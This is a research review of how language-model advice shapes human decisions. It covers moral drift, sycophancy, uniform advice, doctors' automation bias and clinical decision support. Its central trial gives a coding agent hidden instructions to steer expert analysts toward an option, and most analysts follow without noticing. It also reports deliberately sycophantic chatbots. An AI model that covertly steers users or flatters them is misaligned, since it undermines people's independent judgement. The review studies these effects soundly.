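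The unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general rise. But individual researchers were inconsistent. The two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A researcher's score would have to move by more than 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had really changed. The importance researchers gave to each feature did not detectably change.

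The drift may therefore be mostly noise. The experiment also does not show that AI-generated ideas caused any of it, because no group rated only ideas written by people.

The inconsistency can distort measurements of lasting influence. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their system to select ideas that matched the first scores, and the new selection scored 0.29 points higher. After they subtracted each researcher's change on the unchanged idea, the difference was −0.16 (−0.77 to 0.45), which is no clear evidence of improvement. A study that surveyed chatbot users before and after a month of advice, without a control group, could similarly mistake inconsistent answers for an effect of the advice.

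### Do people who ask the same models become more alike?

The models in the values experiment gave different participants very similar replies. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, replies from the same model about the same dilemma scored about 0.89, compared with about 0.5 for the participants' own messages.

Some of this ended up in the advice that participants wrote. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages the model had sent them, and with the messages the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. The percentage of content words in the advice that also appeared in the messages was 5 to 7 points higher for the person's own conversation than for the other participant's. The advice was also closer in meaning to the person's own conversation. Participants couldn't paste text, and the longest phrase shared by the advice and the messages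 averaged fewer than two content words, so they were absorbing the model's language rather than copying it.

Their advice still did not become detectably more like other participants' advice. The dilemma explained 81% of the variation in a simplified map of the texts, while which model participants used, or whether they read instead of chatting, explained 0.6%. However, everyone in the reading group had read the same text about a given dilemma, which could have made their advice more alike and hidden a similar effect of the conversations. So the result doesn't show that people who consult models write as differently from each other as people who use no AI.

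*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a control group without AI and found some convergence in people's decisions. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, chosen at random, they then talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes.

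Without a chat, people with opposite leanings ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chat with the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to drive people apart. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the arguments against apparently had more influence because they were new to the user. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence largely disappeared, but people did not end up further apart than without a chat.

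Part of this convergence came from people getting closer to the right answer, since the chatbot reduced errors on questions that had one. But the gap between the groups narrowed about as much on matters of preference. Two groups' averages can also move closer while choices within each group become more varied, so the result does not show that choices became more uniform overall.

Whether using a language model makes people's choices more alike may depend on whether they still make the choice themselves. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people choose films, books or podcasts from a list of 150. When ChatGPT's general recommendations were at the top of the list, people's choices were not detectably more popular or less varied than when the order was random. When ChatGPT chose for people without knowing anything about them, it picked much more popular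 items than they had picked themselves. Giving it a profile of the person corrected this but narrowed the range of things it chose. The last two results come from handing over the decision, which goes further than taking advice.

An older experiment suggests that similarity can persist. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that students who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks kept producing more similar ideas after they lost access to it, but the boost to their creativity disappeared. The study had only 61 participants, and coming up with ideas is different from choosing between options.

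### What is uniform about the advice

Advice from large language models varies less than advice from people. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 situations that people had described in Reddit forums, on subjects from debt to domestic violence. For each situation, they used the top-rated human reply and replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

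Another model scored every reply on whether it comforted or challenged the person, and on whether it helped them make their own informed choice. These scores sorted the replies into five types: constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that bypasses the person's judgement, and harshness that offers no way forward. The researchers use "persona collapse" to mean that models default to constructive support whatever the situation. The table shows how often three different scoring models classified replies as constructive support.

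| Scoring model | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 78.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.5% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 65.4% |

The chatbots were far more uniform than people by all three scoring models' ratings, but only the first model's ratings support the claim that nearly every chatbot reply fell into one category. That model's ratings of informed choice exactly matched a researcher's in only 47% of test cases. The category is also broad, since it includes emotionally neutral replies that engage with the person's choices.

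Human and model replies differed most clearly where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. GPT-5.4-nano classified 93% of human replies there as something other than constructive support, compared with 26% of Gemini's. For GPT-5.1, that share never exceeded about 1% on any subject. Training seems to be one cause. In the open model Olmo 3, the share of supportive replies rose from 27% to 74% after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

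More variety would not necessarily be better. By the same scoring, about two-fifths of the human replies were either harsh without being helpful or comforting in a way that bypassed the person's judgement. When Kumar and colleagues trained models to imitate human replies, the variety returned, but experienced advice-givers ranked those models above the original only about a quarter of the time.

Chatbots can respond to everyone in the same manner without leading them to the same decisions. If two sisters quarrel and a chatbot supports each of them, they get the same kind of reply but may end up disagreeing more. People are more likely to choose alike when chatbots give them the same recommendation. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) found that, whatever the company, models mostly recommended standing out over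 competing as a commodity, and long-term over short-term strategies. If every firm in a market took that advice, customers who only want the cheapest product might find no firm that caters to them. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers likened the models to a junior consultant, which raises the question of how varied human advice would have been.

Different models may also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers had 25 models each answer open-ended questions 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, and show that suitable prompts make the answers more diverse. The Reddit comparison largely avoids the first objection because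 the human and model replies addressed the same situations.

#### Better individual decisions, worse collective ones

Shared advice can make each person more accurate and a group less accurate. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity, with independent errors that average out to zero and have a variance of σ². Each then gives a weight of *w* to the same piece of advice, which has the same error variance. The error variance of the group's average is

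$$\frac{(1-w)^2\sigma^2}{n} + w^2\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows, because the advice's error is the same for everyone. If each person gives the advice a weight of one-third, their own error variance falls to 56% of what it was, but the error variance of a 100-person average rises from 1% of σ² to about 12%. That average would become more accurate only if the advice had less than a twentieth of a person's error variance.

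People's own errors are never fully independent, so the real loss would be smaller than in this example. But experiments that score participants one at a time can still miss the harm that uniform advice does to a group, such as a committee whose members all consulted the same model before voting.

### Months of daily advice

No one yet knows how taking a model's advice every day for months changes the way people decide. Two randomised trials of regular chatbot use each lasted about four weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) summarises one by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation made no significant difference to the outcomes. Those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but people who are already struggling may use it more. In the other, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, the daily conversations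 shifted people's preferences between discussing personal issues with an AI and with a person, even among those who had not chosen that kind of support.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covered a longer period, but without random assignment. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and again about a year later, when only 37% responded. The study is more about companionship than advice, and it can't show whether the app changed people or whether people who were changing used it differently.

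Short experiments can't fill the gap, because the long-run effect depends on something they don't measure. Suppose that each conversation shifts a person by *s*, and that a share *r* of any shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total approaches

$$s + rs + r^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

If none of a conversation's effect lasts until the next one, the total never exceeds the effect of one conversation, *s*. If half lasts, the total can grow to twice *s*, and if 90% lasts, to ten times *s*. An experiment with a single session and no follow-up measures only *s*.

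Adding one follow-up isn't enough either. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, about three-quarters of the shift towards judging by consequences remained after two weeks. If it faded at a constant rate, about 98% of it remained from each day to the next. The formula then predicts that daily conversations would build up to nearly 50 times the effect of the first, which is absurd. At some point people must reach the limit of how far their judgments can shift, grow bored or learn to discount what the model tells them. They could also come to rely on it more, as in the DeepMind experiment, where participants became more willing to accept a chatbot's suggestions over five days.

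Testing whether a whole population comes to decide alike is even harder, because people pass advice on. Someone in the group without a chatbot may hear a chatbot's recommendation from a colleague. Researchers could get around this by assigning whole workplaces to use different models, or none, for six months and then comparing how much decisions vary within each workplace. But chatbots are already so widely used that it may be hard to find enough workplaces willing to go without them.

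## How far do professionals follow a model on judgement calls?

In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen and colleagues tested whether experts who work with an AI agent decide for themselves what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. An AI agent is a model that can carry out tasks such as writing and running code. The paper describes the assumption that experts make these decisions, while the agent does the calculations and gives advice.

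Such agents are already fairly common in research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. One in five used a coding agent more than once a week, and among economists, 39% did. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely to do so as tenured professors. The real share was probably lower, because the survey recruited people for a study that offered them a paid Claude account.

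### An advisory service for farms

The trial's 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour on an analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for any member farm that wanted it. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. IT之家 (ITHome, 2026), a Chinese technology site, reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* that the cooperative's board had set a threshold of about a 3–4% improvement.

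Participants had to make four analytical decisions before the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists all five, each with two defensible options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare changes in productivity over time |
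| Farms to cover | All members | Only farms that joined the service |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

The first decision can determine whether the result meets the board's threshold. Suppose that farms using the service produce 5% more per hectare but spend 4% more on labour, seed and fertiliser. The increase in yield per hectare is above the threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1% (1.05 / 1.04 ≈ 1.01), which is well below it. Neither measure is wrong, and a cooperative whose members are short of land might care more about yield per hectare, while one whose members are short of cash might care more about yield per unit of cost.

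A coin flip set the agent's lean, the option it would favour, for each participant and each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the fullest account of the design outside the paper, explains that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for this option. The agent also had to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted the lean. Unlike the hidden goals in the experiments on index funds and medical cases, the lean never required the agent to recommend something harmful. No participant suspected that someone had set the lean.

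### What 86% agreement means

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. The agent favoured each option half the time, so if it had no influence the figure would be about 50%, even if most participants preferred the same option. For example, if 90% of analysts preferred yield per hectare and ignored the agent, 90% would match it when it favoured yield per hectare and 10% would match it when it favoured yield per unit of cost, an average of 50%.

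Herdağdelen and colleagues measured the effect of the lean as the difference in how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative. If 86% choose yield per hectare in the first case and 14% in the second, the effect is 72 percentage points. With two options and a fair coin, the two figures are related by

$$\text{effect} = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$$

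If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the 72 points can also be read as the percentage of decisions in which participants took whichever option the coin selected. In the other 28%, they would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin matched it half the time, which adds the remaining 14 points of agreement.

The agent's lean probably changed about 36% of the decisions, not 72%, because about half the time that people went with the coin, it would have matched what they'd have chosen on their own. That is a large effect for a coin flip, but much smaller than "86%" may suggest.

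### From four choices to a recommendation

The researchers had registered four estimates. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the lean made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| Choosing a final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
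| Abandoning a side already taken | 53 points | < 0.001 |

The 17-point effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant and, by the formula above, corresponds to agreement of only 58.5%. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each participant made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions. A simple comparison of 25 people with 25 others has a margin of error of about 27 points either way.

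The agent also had less room to influence this decision directly, because once an analyst has an estimate of 5% and the board wants at least 3–4%, the recommendation more or less follows. An agent would have more success changing the result earlier, when the analyst is choosing how to measure productivity.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the earlier leans did have this effect. Predictions based only on the leans were right for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. But four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so there were only about three people for each. A rule that picks the most common recommendation within each combination would be right about three-quarters of the time when checked on the same people, even if the leans had no effect. The mechanism is plausible, but the prediction needs testing on new analysts, which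 would give much stronger evidence.

### Did the experts defer?

When the experts followed the agent, they probably often had no view of their own to give up. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When an analyst has no strong reason to prefer one of two sound options, accepting the agent's suggestion is a reasonable way to choose. It was also the easiest way, because the agent was writing the code and would presumably use its preferred option unless someone objected.

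This can't explain the whole effect. Even if participants followed the agent in all of those passive decisions, they must have followed it in at least 77% of the others for the total to reach 86%.

Better evidence of deference comes from participants who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The exact rate is uncertain because the agent usually spoke first, so there can't have been many such cases. Some participants may have switched because they heard a good argument, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they just went along with it.

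If the agent did persuade them, it did so by presenting one side, since it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An analyst who hears three good reasons for measuring yield per hectare, and none against, could be convinced without having weighed the alternative. A study could separate persuasion from going along by having the agent state a preference without giving reasons. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, a recommendation alone shifted people's answers.

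KIberblick points out that the same thing happens in meetings without any AI, where the first person to propose a number or a method anchors the discussion. This is a fair objection to treating the result as peculiar to AI. The trial had no group that worked with a human assistant arguing for one side, so it can't show whether a confident colleague would have had less influence than Claude did.

### Does it matter if both options are sound?

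An analyst who takes either of two defensible options hasn't over-relied on the agent, because neither is wrong. Her analysis may well be better than one done without AI. According to ITHome, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes rather than 90. The trial didn't randomise who had the agent, since all 50 participants had it, and the people who worked without it may have differed in other ways. But if the figures are even roughly right, a client might gladly accept an arbitrary choice between two good measures to get an analysis that is less likely to have serious flaws.

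Analysts aren't neutral when they work on their own, either. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) notes that independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions. Politics can be part of the reason. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis of many teams' work on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, which found that researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed. When two coding agents received the same anti-immigration belief in their instructions, they changed some of their methods, but their estimates hardly moved. On that question, at least, an agent's estimate might be less slanted than a researcher's.

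Some of these choices aren't really the analyst's to make. Whether the cooperative should value output per hectare or output per unit of cost depends on what its members want. An analyst who had thought about this could have asked the board or reported both results. One who took the agent's measure without considering the other would be making the choice for the members, without their knowing there was one. Turner, who largely agrees with the researchers, worries about analyses that look sound but rest on judgement calls their author barely considered. KIberblick observes that a colleague who reviews the work for mistakes won't find any, because nothing in it is wrong.

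#### Leans that nobody assigned

In ordinary use, nobody assigns the agent a lean at random. When the researchers ran it without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so using it could make analysts' choices more alike. Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. Two of them would then make all four choices the same way about 6% of the time. If they all followed a shared lean as closely as the trial's participants followed theirs, two analysts would match on all four about 33% of the time. A client who hired both for independent opinions could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. An agent that wasn't instructed to argue for one side would probably have less influence, so 33% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

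An agent's choice of method can also have trivial causes. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked an agent to estimate average effects in a survey. It reported effects for individuals every time in R, and effects for the whole population in Python. Both are legitimate, but the choice seemed to depend on which software libraries are popular in each language rather than on the research question. In a second test, modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had found that the data violated core assumptions of the model, but no run of the agent found this.

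Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts can reproduce much of the disagreement among human teams, so the uniformity isn't inevitable. A client could in principle ask for several different analyses instead of one.

### What could be wrong with the trial

The study had only 50 participants, but they made 200 analytical decisions between them, and a 72-point effect is far too large to be due to chance. The small sample matters more for the other results, such as the effect on the final recommendation.

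The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Even in the worst case, where all 17 followed the agent on all four decisions, the other 33 would still have followed it about 79% of the time, an effect of about 58 points. The late registration is therefore no reason to doubt the main finding, though the borderline results deserve more suspicion.

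What analysts would do with a real client is less clear. The cooperative was fictional and the data synthetic, so no farmer would lose an advisory service because of a careless choice. An analyst whose reputation depended on the report might consider the alternatives more carefully, or less carefully if she also had a deadline and other projects.

The participants were also experts in the method but not in farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist who has debated yield measures for 20 years would probably have a view before seeing the agent's advice. But consultants and government analysts often work on subjects they know little about, so the set-up isn't that unusual.

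All three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the company sells the agent they tested. It's unclear which way this would bias the study. Customers adopting random preferences is awkward for a company that wants people to oversee its products, but fewer errors in less time is good advertising. Anthropic has also long had an interest in showing that such problems deserve research. An outside team could settle much of this by repeating the trial with another company's agent and real clients.

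### What professionals notice

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The figure doesn't show that the other 85% were unaware of its influence. Someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give her reason without saying where it came from, just as she probably wouldn't name a textbook that had taught it to her. And if the lean changed only about a third of the analytical decisions, many participants had good reason to regard the recommendation as mostly their own.

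A reader could not have detected the agent's influence from the answers. Confidence did not reveal it either, since people who followed the agent's lean every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Researchers could test awareness better with the method from the early ChatGPT experiment on the trolley problem. They could ask analysts what they would have chosen without the agent, then compare the answers of analysts whose agents leaned in opposite directions.

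Research without language models provides better evidence about whether professionals notice that they are being influenced. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. In another experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the number they rolled affected their decision.

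Requarth argues that expertise helps people notice when a suggestion is wrong, but not when their view of the whole problem has shifted. A neuroscientist may reject every change that a chatbot proposes to a grant application and still worry about the weakness it highlighted. This is plausible, but the evidence from estate agents and lawyers shows only that experts can be influenced without knowing it, not that AI does this more than other sources. Knowing about AI may not help either. Among people who used ChatGPT on questions from a law school admission test, those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

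#### Does experience protect them?

In the farm trial, according to ITHome, none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with 50 people, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference of less than about 10 points between the more experienced half and the less experienced half. Experience might therefore reduce the agent's influence somewhat, but not by a large amount.

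In a smaller study, experts did behave differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent to do a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the link between delegation and invalid work is only a correlation.

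Both results could be true if expertise mainly protects people from errors. An expert can recognise the flaw in an invalid solution, but yield per hectare is a valid measure. An analyst who carefully checks the agent's work will therefore find nothing to object to, and may never ask why the agent didn't use the other measure.

### Screening job applicants

An employer can reasonably interview either of two equally qualified applicants, but it can't reasonably pick the white one every time. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington studied such decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios. The résumés were of comparable quality, and names and affinity group memberships suggested whether each applicant was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

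Participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had simulated them to control how strongly the advice favoured one racial group. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose applicants from each group at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. That figure is the highest rate in any condition, not an average, so it isn't comparable with the 86% in the farm trial.

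The participants were people recruited online, not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job because of their choices. The experiment therefore shows that biased recommendations can change how people screen résumés, but not how far they would change a recruiter's decisions. Recruiters have training and legal duties that might make them more careful. But they may have hundreds of applications to get through, which would make a model's shortlist more attractive.

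Under some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor or unimportant. A recruiter with a low opinion of the software may still be influenced by it, like the investors who distrusted AI but still used its advice.

In the farm trial, a reader who knew both yield measures could at least ask the analyst why she had picked one. Reviewing a single hiring decision reveals much less, because the person hired is qualified. If an employer has 100 vacancies, each with one white and one Black finalist of equal merit, impartial recruiters would hire about 50 white applicants. If a model always recommended the white finalist and recruiters followed it 90% of the time, they would hire 90, and the employer would discover the bias only by counting hires across all the vacancies.

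## How do professionals use recommendations whose results can be checked?

Researchers can check the results of decisions by doctors, customer-support staff and shopkeepers, because a diagnosis can be wrong, a customer's problem can remain unsolved and a shop can lose money. They could not do this for the farm analysts, whose options were both sound. Checkable results let researchers tell whether professionals made use of good advice. Researchers can also look for automation bias, which is over-reliance on an automated recommendation, especially by trained staff who could have caught the error.

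### Doctors with a better adviser

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. For each case, the doctors listed up to three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps they would take. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

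The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval: −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4.

One likely reason is that the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a refined prompt, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. Patients who ask chatbots about their symptoms similarly fail to draw out much of the model's knowledge. The scoring may also have favored GPT-4, because it gave credit for listing relevant findings as well as for the diagnosis. GPT-4's 92% also comes from only three runs through the cases.

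The same group then tested decisions about treatment and further tests in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). In the study, 92 doctors worked through five cases that revealed new information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the doctors who used it nearly matched its score.

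Doctors using GPT-4 also spent almost two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers. Adjusting for answer length reduced their scoring advantage to 3.7 points. Graders gave credit for good ideas but did not deduct points for bad ones, so doctors could raise their scores by adding the model's suggestions to their own. The researchers therefore rated possible harm separately, and found severe potential harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

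Later trials found clearer gains in diagnosis. LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reports that doctors in a trial by its computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. All 58 doctors had received training in AI, so we can't tell from the trial how much the training contributed. They also scored much lower without a model than the Americans had, which may have left more room for improvement.

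*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used a model for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither clearly beat the model alone.

### When half the cases come with an error

These trials measured what doctors gained from a model's ordinary advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested how much worse doctors do when the advice is wrong. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive the original recommendations and the other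 half to receive recommendations with serious errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

Doctors who received the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). The accuracy of the diagnosis they considered most likely was 90.5% and 76.1% respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

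Both differences are averages over all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted drop in correct diagnoses was about 37 points in the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger.

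However, the trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was harm from the wrong advice. A 37-point drop from 90.5% would leave doctors right about 54% of the time in the altered cases. If they would have been right 60% of the time on their own, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 6 points, and the rest of the gap is the benefit the other group got from its advice. If they would have been right 90% of the time on their own, nearly the whole gap is automation bias.

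In a Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. An AI assistant listened in and generated possible diagnoses. Doctors could see these in a randomly selected set of consultations, and the rest served as the comparison.

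When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't see it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Hard cases can mislead doctors and models in the same way. Without the comparison to doctors who couldn't see the suggestion, researchers would have blamed the assistant for all of these errors and inferred severe automation bias.

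Overall, the assistant increased how often doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three, from 62% of consultations to 75%. The comparison favored the assistant because the doctors without it couldn't look anything up. The company behind the assistant also helped test it.

Experience seems to offer some protection against recommendations that are factually wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The experiment did not use a language model, and the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust.

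### Can doctors tell which advice to take?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance with a judge-advisor system. Each of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a model-based tool that retrieves and cites medical sources. They rated whether the sources supported the answer and could then change their own.

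Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though no control group revised its answers without advice. The counts in the paper make it possible to work out how often the doctors and CORA were right together and apart:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was right at first | 473 decisions | 48 decisions, of which doctors changed 17 to a wrong answer |
| Doctor was wrong at first | 171 decisions, of which doctors corrected 110 | 44 decisions |

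The doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They adopted 64% of CORA's correct answers that contradicted their own, but gave up only 35% of their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. The lay readers who judged a model's medical answers were far worse at this.

Even so, the doctors would have scored higher by following CORA every time, since it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). In 61 decisions they rejected correct advice that would have fixed a mistake, and in 17 they abandoned a right answer when CORA was wrong. Under-reliance therefore lowered their scores more than over-reliance did, although the paper's title mentions only over-reliance. Without either kind of mistake, they would have reached 94%.

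This doesn't mean that doctors should defer to such a tool in a clinic. The participants couldn't have known how accurate CORA would be on these questions, and an exam question comes with the relevant facts already selected. Accepting a wrong answer can also do more harm than rejecting a right one, for example if it leads to unnecessary surgery.

Doctors followed CORA more often when they thought a cited source supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. They adopted 77% of its corrections when they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, compared with 34% when they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctors had been right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, so some doctors may have judged the sources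 supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

### A model that reads the notes during a consultation

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model in real consultations rather than on exam questions. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat patients on their own after three years of academic training and a one-year internship. While the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to open. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can then disregard.

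*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. Physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions reported for the main study period.

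| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% of visits | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These reductions are large enough to matter at a chain with 400,000 visits a year, but the reviewers judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but forgot to write it down would look careless to a reviewer, so some of the improvement could be better record-keeping. That would explain why history-taking improved most. The fall in wrong prescriptions is harder to explain this way, though a fuller note can also make a prescription look more reasonable.

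Agreement among the reviewers about whether a visit contained an error was only fair. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

#### What made clinicians respond to the alerts

Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. The tool also ran invisibly for clinicians who didn't have access, so Penda could count their visits too. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended this way, so showing clinicians the warnings had hardly any effect. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

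Several changes came before or during that fall:

- **Timing.** In early tests, warnings appeared when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the warnings to the moment a clinician finishes a section of the notes.
- **Speed.** The tool slowed down once many clinicians were using it at the same time. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.
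- **Fewer irrelevant warnings.** Penda stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics didn't have and details that its staff didn't normally collect.
- **Pressure and support.** Managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians, and Penda told each of them how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'.

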